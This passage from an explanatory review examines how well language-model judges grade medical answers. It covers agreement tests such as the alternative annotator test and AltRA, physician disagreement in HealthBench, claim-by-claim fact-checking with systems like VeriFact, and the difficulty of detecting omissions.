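| All 56 answers | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.426 |
| Notes of a doctor's visit (31) | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| Answers to medical questions (25) | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.520 |

The argument that favours the jury also implies that BERTScore is a better rater than a clinician. This is hard to believe, because BERTScore is an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer, not of whether its statements are true. On the visit notes, the jury did worse than both the clinicians and the word-overlap score ROUGE-L. The jury's interval for all 56 answers runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with the jury being far worse than clinicians or much better.

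The ICC also can't show whether the jury marked every answer too high by the same amount, because Bedi and colleagues standardised each rater's scores before comparing them.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons includes a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one based on leave-one-out comparison. Their test needs at least three human annotators, in this case physicians, and usually between 50 and 100 cases. It works as follows:

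1. Remove one physician from the panel.
2. For each case, check whether the judge or the removed physician agrees with more of the remaining physicians. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the judge did at least as well as the physician, and the share in which the physician did at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the physician's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that physician.
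5. Repeat this for every physician, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. Suppose that in 100 cases the physician does better in 15, the judge does better in 10, and they tie in 75. Counting ties for both, the physician's share is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.85. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, so the judge wins even though the physician did better more often.

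The paper sets the largest margin for experts because their time is the most expensive. In medicine, this makes the test most lenient where a mistake may do the most harm. The paper lets researchers choose a smaller margin when mistakes are harmful, and suggests that they could require the judge to beat more than half of the annotators in high-stakes fields. A hospital should probably use both the smaller margin and the stricter requirement.

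Rare errors cause a more serious problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and that each of three physicians independently catches 70% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. The kappa between two of these physicians is about 0.36. A judge that never flags anything then competes with one of them:

| Who agrees with more of the other two physicians? | Answers out of 1,000 |
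|---|---|
| The judge that never flags | 30 |
| The removed physician | 17 |
| Tie | 953 |

The useless judge scores higher than the physicians. When only one physician flags an answer, it is usually a false alarm, and the judge gets credit for agreeing with the other two, who did not flag it. With the recommended margin, the judge would easily pass on 100 cases.

Something similar happened in the paper's own experiments. In one data set, experts rated how faithfully machine-written summaries follow their source, and 89% of the ratings were the top score of 5. The only model that passed on this quality was Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, though its ratings for the whole data set barely correlated with the experts' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues discuss this result and recommend giving rare labels more weight, which is a necessary correction for anyone who uses the test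 for safety.

A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem. It replaces one of three human ratings of each case with the judge's and compares the panel's agreement before and after, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) very probably rises by less than 10%. In the example with 50 unsafe answers, replacing one rater with the judge that never flags would reduce alpha from about 0.36 to 0.16. The judge would fail because the test allows a drop of only 0.06.

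The newer test also works when different people rate different cases, which is common with busy physicians. In 201 pairings of a model with a data set, the model passed 71 times, or 95 times with the best prompt for each pairing. The data sets cover subjects such as restaurant reviews, irony and photographs, so these pass rates don't apply to medicine, but they show that success depends heavily on the task. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random ratings can pass when people hardly agree.

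### How much do physicians disagree?

Both tests need a panel that agrees reasonably well, and physicians grading medical answers often don't. The largest body of evidence is the set of grades OpenAI collected to check HealthBench's judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed its 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Since they passed 77% of the answers, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

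Unusually strict or lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion explains 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and HealthBench's labels for the cases explained almost none of the remaining 81.8%.

The paper attributes the leftover variation to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to their own inconsistency. This overstates the disagreement, because the statistical model has no separate term for the quality of the answer. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, the difference adds to the leftover variation even though every physician agrees on both. A rough estimate, based on how often physicians split on a case, is that disagreement about the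 same case makes up around 60% of all the variation and differences between cases make up around 20%.

Two physicians who each pass 77% of answers are equally lenient, but they may pass different answers, so a figure of 2.4% also doesn't mean that one physician is as good as another.

One source of disagreement, missing information or an ambiguous question, is easier to fix. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was an unsettled medical question.

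This is plausible because graders of the chatbot's "yes" to the mother asking about acetaminophen have to guess the baby's age and the product, and they may guess differently. But when the evidence itself is unsettled, they may all agree that a good answer should say so. Test designers can therefore reduce disagreement slightly by supplying the missing details. The effect is small because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians agree. Adding details would also remove the cases that test whether an answering model detects missing information.

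Physicians split on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, more than average. A single physician's grade is therefore a particularly weak reference standard for these cases, where a wrong verdict could matter most.

HealthBench's data can't fully show whether a judge can substitute for a physician either, because 94% of the cases have only two graders. The AltRA test needs three per case, and Calderon and colleagues also recommend three. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a large part. In a breast biopsy study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-read samples with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

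Disagreement between physicians limits the score that even a perfect judge can get. Suppose each case has a right answer, each physician finds it 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, about the rate in HealthBench. A judge that was always right would agree with a physician in only 87% of cases, because the physician's mistakes would count against it. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of a larger panel raises this limit, provided the physicians don't all make the same mistakes.

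### Why equal agreement may not mean equal judgement

An imperfect judge can also reach 87% agreement. If the judge and the physician are each right in 87% of cases, and half of the judge's mistakes fall on cases the physician also gets wrong, the two will agree in 87% of cases. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a judge that is better than physicians from one that repeats their errors.

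Physicians and language models are likely to share errors in medicine because they learn from much of the same literature. If a recommended dose has recently changed, a panel may accept an answer with the old dose, and so may the judge. The study will count this as agreement, and would mark the judge wrong if it rejected the old dose. MedQADE has a similar weakness because physicians and judges saw the same flashcard answer, so an error on the card could mislead both. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels. The problem is worse when the expert labels are incomplete.

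Easy cases can also make a weak judge look good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are easy, and the physician and the judge both grade those 900 correctly. On the 100 hard ones, the physician is right 80 times and the judge 50 times, no better than tossing a coin. Overall, the physician is right on 98% of answers and the judge on 95%. Many studies would be too small to detect that difference.

How often judges agree with experts can depend on what they are grading. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five judges graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched the experts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 70.0% of the time on how much harm it could do and 68.2% on whether it left something out. Nearly all the answers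 were in line with consensus, which makes a high score on that criterion easier to get. But the judges also caught almost all of 35 plausible but false answers that the researchers had written to fool them, so the high score isn't only a result of easy cases. An average over all the criteria would have hidden the judges' weakness on harm and omissions.

Most seriously, a judge's errors may be concentrated in dangerous cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that 10 of these are dangerous. A physician and a judge each miss 10 wrong answers and raise the same number of false alarms, so they have the same sensitivity, specificity and kappa. If the physician's misses are spread evenly across the wrong answers, only one of them is dangerous, but all 10 of the judge's could be.

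Detecting such a pattern requires far more dangerous cases than most studies include. To be 95% confident that a judge misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, researchers need to test it on at least 59 of them, and it has to catch every one (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). If 1% of answers are dangerous, a random sample would need about 5,900 answers to include that many. Croxford and colleagues tested their judge on 40 summaries, and the validation of MedHELM's jury used 56 answers. Researchers could more practically collect or write dangerous answers on purpose and report those results separately from the results for ordinary cases.

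### The case for substitution

People who favor replacing physicians with automated judges can reply that all these objections apply to physicians too. Physicians learn from the same textbooks, overlook errors and do worse on hard cases. Nobody asks a new panel member to prove that their mistakes differ from the others'. On this view, a judge should be compared with the next physician the team could realistically recruit, and most chatbot answers would get no review without a judge.

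In 49 of the 71 pairings that passed the AltRA test, replacing a person with the judge increased the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is better than one more annotator from the same pool. Higher agreement could also come from shared errors, but one of their data sets, a collection of simple photographs, has independent labels for checking accuracy. On that data set, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

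*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best medical evidence. For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians chose three key facts that a discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. A jury of ten language models voted on whether each fact was present in summaries written by two AI systems. The reference standard was the majority verdict of seven physicians. The team decided in advance to count the jury as good enough if its kappa was no more than 0.10 below a single physician's, measured by leave-one-out comparison.

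On summaries from the first system, the jury's kappa was 0.81 and the average physician's was 0.67. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 below the physician to 0.29 above, so the jury clearly met the requirement. On the second system's summaries, the jury was only 0.02 ahead, and the interval runs from 0.11 below to 0.15 above, with the lower end just outside the margin. The paper reports a P value below 0.001 for both comparisons, but the second interval implies a value of about 0.04, which still favours the jury but much less decisively than the paper suggests.

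This is good evidence that a jury can replace a physician in checking for facts that physicians have already judged important. The study doesn't validate the jury's ability to find false statements, because the seven physicians assessed only whether the facts were present.

Genovese and colleagues conclude that judges should be "supportive rather than substitutive". Several of them also worked on the Mayo Clinic judge, which had some of the best results in this area. Their position may be too cautious for narrow tasks like the one in MedFactEval, where the jury did at least as well as a typical physician.

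For broader tasks, the reply doesn't cover a hospital that lets a judge grade answers alone, which replaces the whole panel. The alternative annotator test compares the judge with one physician at a time, and the AltRA test replaces one rating in three. Physicians have different blind spots, so when many of them share the grading, one physician's mistaken belief affects only the answers that physician reads. A judge that wrongly accepts an outdated dose can repeat the mistake in every answer that mentions the drug.

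## How do judges check whether clinical statements are true?

A judge can check a general medical claim, such as "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin", against guidelines or published research. But only a patient's record can support a claim about that patient, such as "Mr Shah takes warfarin".

A statement that is true in general can be wrong for a particular patient. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,524 short passages from medical answers twice, once as general statements and once for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differed for 124 passages (4.9%), mostly in answers about detailed patient cases. Annotators agreed less on the second label (kappa 0.47) than on the first (0.66).

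### Splitting a text into claims

Most automated fact-checkers use a method called decompose-then-verify. A language model splits the text into short claims, a search program retrieves evidence for each one, and a judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by that evidence. The score is the fraction of claims labeled as supported.

Splitting text into claims and checking each one became standard with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested chatbots on short biographies. Its main argument for splitting was that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would miss. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. An automated version estimated each chatbot's overall score to within two percentage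 points. Such an average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this roughly meets the assumptions. Medical records meet them much less well. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a text that makes only one claim gets 100% if that claim is true.

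### A discharge note, claim by claim

Suppose a language model drafts this note for a patient who is going home:

> Mrs Lee came in on 3 March with pneumonia and received ceftriaxone. She has no history of heart failure. We stopped her apixaban on 5 March because of a nosebleed, and she should restart it on 12 March.

Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic and apixaban is a blood thinner. The note contains seven claims:

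| Claim | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Lee came in on 3 March | Admission note of 3 March | Supported |
| She had pneumonia | Chest X-ray report | Supported |
| She received ceftriaxone | Medication chart | Supported |
| She has no history of heart failure | Cardiologist's diagnosis of heart failure from 2021 | Contradicted |
| The team stopped apixaban on 5 March | Medication chart | Supported |
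| The reason was a nosebleed | None | Unaddressed |
| She should restart apixaban on 12 March | Plan to restart on 19 March | Contradicted |

The record supports four of the seven claims, or 57%. Restarting a blood thinner a week early could cause serious bleeding, but a wrong restart date lowers the note's score no more than a wrong admission date would.

Careless splitting can hide both contradictions. If the splitting model drops the "no" and writes "Mrs Lee has a history of heart failure", the record supports the claim. If it drops the date and writes "She should restart apixaban", the record supports that too. The score rises to six out of seven (86%), although the note is unchanged.

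Developers have found ways to keep dates from being lost when text is split into claims. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) instructs the model that splits the text to attach a date to every claim, and to use the note's date to convert words such as "yesterday" into actual dates. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) stores each claim in four parts: the thing described, its attribute, the value and the time.

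Negative claims are also hard to check when the evidence contains nothing about the finding. For example, a note might include "no known allergies" when nobody asked about allergies. The checking prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), which is used to compare notes with consultation transcripts, accepts a claim of absence only if the patient or clinician explicitly denied the finding. This rule is sensible, but the prompt always accepts the placeholder "Not documented". If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note has "Allergies: not documented", the check will pass that entry.

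The number of claims also depends on which model does the splitting. *FactEHR*, a data set built from 2,168 clinical notes, compares several models at this step. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and was inconsistent. If the judge labelled whole sentences instead of claims, Mrs Lee's note would score one out of three, or 33%. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the splitting method.

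### VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to hospital records with VeriFact, a system from Stanford. They tested it on the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. VeriFact splits both the summary and the patient's earlier notes into statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the notes. A judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" (the record contradicts or only partly supports it) or "Not Addressed" (the record doesn't mention it).

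In one case, a machine-written summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The patient had septic shock and needed a tube, but the nurses' notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact rejected the statement, but only because the splitting step had kept the cause and the treatment in one claim. Separate claims about the shock and the tube would both have passed.

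The test used the records of 100 intensive care patients. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. The table gives the results for summaries written by a language model.

| Unit | One clinician with another | VeriFact with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

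VeriFact's results are good, but they don't show that it is better than a clinician. The paper's abstract suggests that it exceeds the average clinician by comparing 92.7% with 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims. On single claims, the difference is 0.3 points. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version published in the journal NEJM AI, again alongside 88.5% for clinicians. Both comparisons also favour VeriFact because a consensus is easier to agree with than another individual, as with the German flashcard questions.

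Clinicians also agreed least on the statements VeriFact is meant to find. Among single claims that at least one of the three clinicians had labelled "Not Supported", their agreement was 34%. This appears to be an average over pairs of clinicians. If so, it is almost the same as the 33% that would result if they had split two to one on every claim. The reference standard for unsupported claims is therefore much weaker than the overall agreement suggests.

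VeriFact's agreement with the consensus was only about 79% on doctor-written summaries, even after the team merged the two negative labels. The doctors knew things from the bedside and from other wards that were missing from the data. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the team's public data release, explains that the records come mainly from intensive care and lack most notes from elsewhere in the hospital. A statement labeled "Not Addressed" may therefore be correct and needs further checking.

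A statement can also appear unsupported because the search missed the relevant note. Retrieving more facts improved VeriFact's accuracy more than changing any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts. VeriFact may also accept a wrong diagnosis that a doctor has since corrected, if it retrieves older notes that still contain the diagnosis.

### Checking advice against medical knowledge

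A chatbot's general advice can't be checked against a patient record, so the judge must rely on its training or search the medical literature. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against retrieved passages, rewrites the false ones and repeats this up to three times. It labels every claim true or false, even when the passages are inconclusive. The checker in MedSNIP searches the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, for up to five rounds and can abstain if it still can't reach a verdict.

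Iqbal and colleagues also question whether the smallest claim is the right unit. A potassium level can't be called high without its normal range, and in "A because B" both halves may be true while the "because" is false. They grouped 5,755 single claims into the 2,524 passages mentioned above, keeping linked claims together. On three data sets, judges detected false statements at least as well with grouped passages as with single claims, and the system needed 24% to 73% fewer calls to the judge. Among the grouped passages, chains of cause and condition improved most. The gains came mainly with long answers and strong judges. Grouping can also make one false claim among several true ones easier to overlook, so the team left such claims separate.

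Even with these problems, checking each claim can catch errors that a rubric misses, because a rubric tests for what its author expected to see. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and inserted a single clinical error into each. The same judge then graded both versions with the same rubric, and the scores often did not change. In the paper's opening example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

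Rubrics did better when they contained facts to check. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from very detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Checks against retrieved evidence caught some of the inserted errors that rubrics had missed, but they also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a language model had also written the originals, which could have contained errors.

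### Judging the whole answer at once

A judge can also give one verdict on the complete text instead of splitting it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 40 real eConsults, in which a general physician sends a written question to a specialist. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and three physicians decided by majority vote whether its advice agreed with the specialist's. It agreed in 20 cases and disagreed in 20.

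| Method | F1 | Kappa with the physicians' majority | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer judge (DeepSeek R1) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.47–0.90 |
| Decompose-then-verify | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.65 |

DeepSeek R1 was the best of four whole-answer judges on these same 40 cases. Picking the best judge this way somewhat overstates its performance, and the intervals overlap, but all four did better than decompose-then-verify. The paper compares the kappa of 0.75 with a range of 0.69 to 0.90 for physicians, but each physician was measured against a majority that included their own vote. Comparing individuals is fairer. The judge's kappa with the three physicians was 0.65, 0.61 and 0.55, while the physicians' kappas with each other were 0.57, 0.59 and 0.34. On this small sample, the judge agreed with a physician at least as well as another physician typically did.

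Decompose-then-verify had two problems. First, GPT-4.1's answers contained about 25 claims on average, and many had nothing to be checked against. The specialist's reply supported 41.0% of the claims and didn't support 10.1%. It didn't address the other 48.9%, because specialists write short replies. Second, the method gave every claim the same weight, although the physicians said that one or two claims usually decided the case, such as whether to start a new drug.

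The cut-off made this worse. An answer counted as agreeing with the specialist if at least 80% of its claims had support. The method presumably left out the unaddressed claims, since otherwise the average answer would have been far below 80%. Among the remaining claims, the average was 41.0 ÷ (41.0 + 10.1), or about 80%, which is right at the cut-off. An answer with ten supported claims and two unsupported ones would pass with 83%, but a third unsupported claim, however trivial, would make it fail with 77%. Moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem, because the AUC was only 0.745.

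The study measured whether two doctors' answers would lead to the same treatment, not whether every statement was true. Suppose the specialist advises starting a blood thinner, and GPT-4.1 advises against it but agrees on nine routine points. Nine of the ten claims have support, but any physician would still say the two disagree. A judge that compares whole answers therefore suits this question better than one that checks each claim separately.

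For a discharge note, decompose-then-verify is the better starting point. The doctor who signs the note has to correct each false statement, and an overall verdict doesn't show where they are. The evidence is also spread over hundreds of notes, so a separate search for each claim is more likely to find the right note. Ideally, claims that could cause harm would get more weight, but the judge must then be able to recognise them.

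### Combining a judge with human-designed features

In the mental health study by Hussain and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged whole answers and caught only 9% of hallucinations. It had no specialist's reply for comparison, so its judgment of what counted as a hallucination depended on its internal knowledge.

The team did better with a classifier that combines the judge's overall scores with a language model's ratings of narrower features, which the team chose with clinical experts. They argue that a language model can rate hedging or spot an implausible drug name more reliably than it can apply a vague concept such as hallucination. On their own data, F1 rose from 0.17 for the GPT-4o-mini judge to 0.72 for the classifier. The rating for invented names alone reached 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the judge's overall hallucination score.

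The human-designed features may contribute less than the paper suggests. A classifier that used no language model, only simple text statistics such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words, had an F1 of 0.66. One that used the designed features without the judge's scores had 0.60. Another that combined a single probability from Llama 3.3 with basic text statistics had 0.73, matching the full system. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples, whatever the classifier measures. Training also helped with a jury of three models, where a majority vote had an F1 of 0.37 and a classifier trained on the jury's scores had 0.73. With only 87 hallucinations in the data, differences of a few points between these versions mean little.

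A classifier of this kind detects signs that often accompany errors. It doesn't check statements against any source, and it can't show a physician which sentence is wrong. If one chatbot's false answers tend to be long, the classifier may learn to treat length as a sign of error and then fail on another chatbot whose false answers are short.

### Errors that nobody labelled

All these tests assume that the people who labelled the data found the errors. Cecil and Freedman checked that assumption with MDHJudgments, a data set of 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. The researchers had told the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of the answers.

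The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They read each answer in sections, usually a paragraph or list item, and marked any that contained an error. Agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.15. Of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two readers, only six had an error marked by every reader.

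The researchers then gave the same sections to a judge, GPT-5. It had no search tool, and its prompt warned that errors were fairly rare. They sent 834 sections to adjudicators for a closer look:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the judge flagged an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had instructions to insert an error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
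| Annotators flagged an error and the judge did not | 8 |

Two groups adjudicated every section. Medical experts answered first from their own knowledge, then again after reading the comments from whoever had flagged the section. Fact-checkers recruited through Prolific, who had passed its skills test, had to find a trustworthy source. The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. Adjudicators within the same group disagreed on a few more.

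Adding these verdicts to the sections on which first-pass annotators had agreed gave two new reference standards:

| | Errors found (experts' standard) | Errors found (fact-checkers' standard) | Precision (experts / fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% | 87% / 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% / 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% / 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% | 65% | 83% / 81% |

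The judge found more than three times as many errors as a single annotator. But it missed 173 sections in which the experts confirmed an error, so it can't replace the annotators in finding candidate errors. The new runs are a fairer test than the original one. Adjudicators had examined everything the original run flagged, whereas a real error that only a new run found would count as a false alarm.

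Among the annotators, medical professionals found the fewest errors by the experts' standard (12%), compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The professionals could answer from memory, while the other two groups had to consult at least one source for each answer. The groups read different sections, so the ranking is only rough. But medical knowledge alone was not enough. A chatbot wrote that Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis can both cause greasy stools, and the medical expert who adjudicated the answer saw nothing wrong at first. The expert called it a major error after reading the judge's comment that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't cause them, because it affects only the colon.

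That case could also be a warning, because a persuasive comment may lead an adjudicator to the wrong verdict. The experts saw an error unaided in 65% of their readings and changed their verdict to an error in another 20% after reading the comments. The first reading was not neutral either, since the experts knew from the question that some reviewers had noticed issues. Nobody adjudicated a random sample of the sections without flags. Those sections probably contain some errors, in which case both the judge and the annotators found a smaller share of all errors than the table shows.

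Adjudicators did not always agree. Two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections that both read, but their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. One disagreement concerned a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker marked the claim as a fabrication because major clinics' websites did not mention it, while a medical expert accepted it as a possible complication.

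Missing labels can make a judge's precision look much lower than it is. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the sections on which first-pass annotators agreed, its precision was 2%. After adjudication, it was 90% for the same verdicts.

In a simplified example, 100 of 1,000 statements are false and the annotators have found 20 of them. A judge flags 70 of the false statements and 10 true ones, and it is no more likely to catch the errors the annotators found than the ones they missed.

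| | Complete labels | Annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that count as right | 70 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Precision | 88% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Fifty-six of the judge's correct flags count as false alarms because the annotators missed those errors. A second judge that flagged only the 20 errors the annotators found would get a perfect score while missing the other 80. If developers use such labels to choose or train a judge, they will favour one that misses the same errors as the annotators.

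Cecil and Freedman also found the problem in part of MedExpert, a collection of expert-labelled answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, when they applied the same procedure to it. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that the judge had flagged but the published labels treated as correct. Some of these errors were minor or outside the scope of MedExpert's labelling, so the figure doesn't mean that its annotators were careless.

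Adding annotators may not catch more errors if a majority vote decides the label. If three people each independently find a fifth of the errors, a majority vote will keep only about 10% of all errors. Sending every section that anyone flagged to an adjudicator could raise this to at most 49%, because all three people would miss the other 51%. Hussain and colleagues used three readers and a senior expert for disputes, so their labels may also miss errors. GPT-5's precision on their data was only 15%, but some of its apparent false alarms may have been real hallucinations that all three readers missed.

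## Can judges notice what an answer leaves out?

A judge can compare a false statement with a source, but an omission leaves no text to compare. Jonathan May, who works on the ALICE project, says in Ballon's account that "there's an infinity of facts that are unsaid". Most of them don't matter. A reply about acetaminophen for a baby can leave out how the drug works in the body, but it must say that the dose depends on weight. The judge therefore has to work out what a good answer would contain and which parts are essential before it can look for gaps.

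Patients are even less able to notice what an answer leaves out. DeLucia and colleagues point out that an answer describing a drug's benefits but omitting a dangerous interaction gives no sign that anything is missing.

Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

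Language models have the same difficulty outside medicine. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models found most insertions but scored less than half as high on deletions. The proposed cause is that the attention mechanism works by relating pieces of text to each other, and a deletion leaves no text to relate. Marking where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance, but adding such markers to a real answer requires already knowing what it lacks.

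### When the judge decides what is missing

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judges can tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. They tried three kinds of rubric:

- a three-point scale for whether the answer omits anything of clinical significance
- a five-point scale based on how much harm the omissions could do
- a checklist for each question, with every item marked as present or absent.

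The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training. All three are well behind today's best models.

The answers came from two data sets. In MedExpert, which covers pregnancy and young adults' mental health, clinicians had listed the omissions in 540 answers and rated the harm each omission could do. The team called an answer incomplete if it had an omission whose potential harm was rated worse than mild, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

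The labels for the 1,281 HealthBench answers came less directly from clinicians. HealthBench supplies a ready-made "ideal" answer for many of its questions. GPT-4.1 compared these answers with the physicians' criteria, and the team called an answer incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of them. By this rule, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete. The reference standard therefore combines physicians' views of what an answer needs with a language model's view of whether it is there. (The paper's appendix gives stricter cut-offs for both data sets, so the exact percentages need some caution.)

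The highest AUC, 0.66, came from GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale on HealthBench. On MedExpert, no combination did better than 0.56. These figures exclude the checklist results on HealthBench, where the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. The team considered those results circular because the judges had received the same physician-written criteria that GPT-4.1 used to make the labels. The excluded results do suggest that language models largely agree on whether a point is present when told what to look for.

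With these judges, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they chose answers at random. The shortfall is smaller for HealthBench, where 77% of answers are incomplete and clinicians would have to read 69% of all answers even with a perfect judge. For MedExpert, they would have to read only 31% with a perfect judge, so the real judges saved almost none of the work that a perfect one would have.

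Changing the instructions mainly changed how many answers the judges flagged. With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but it did so by flagging nearly every answer. Only 34% of its flags were correct, the same as the share of incomplete answers in the data. Adding worked examples to the three-point scale raised Llama's sensitivity on HealthBench from 4% to 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a lower threshold for flagging. This slightly understates Llama's improvement, since its AUC also rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but the same change reduced GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

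Even when a judge and the reference standard both marked an answer incomplete, the reasons often differed. They matched fully in 24.6% of these cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's comments instead covered missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and on conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) that make lifting unsafe. A developer who revised the answer using only the judge's comments would still leave out the warning about falling weights.

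But the judge's objection seems at least as important as the clinician's. Clinicians probably miss some omissions, just as annotators miss false statements, so some of the judges' false alarms may be real omissions and their true AUC may be higher than measured. The comparison of reasons is also uncertain because it was done by GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges.

Incomplete labels can't explain the omissions that the judges missed. When a judge passed an incomplete answer, its explanation did not mention the gap recorded in the reference standard in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric.

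### Missing facts in consultation notes

A consultation note should be easier to check for omissions, because everything it could leave out is in the transcript. Sebastian Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of notes. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company, and the team recommends a method it designed. The team has released the note pairs, its prompts and its results on those pairs, so others can check the work.

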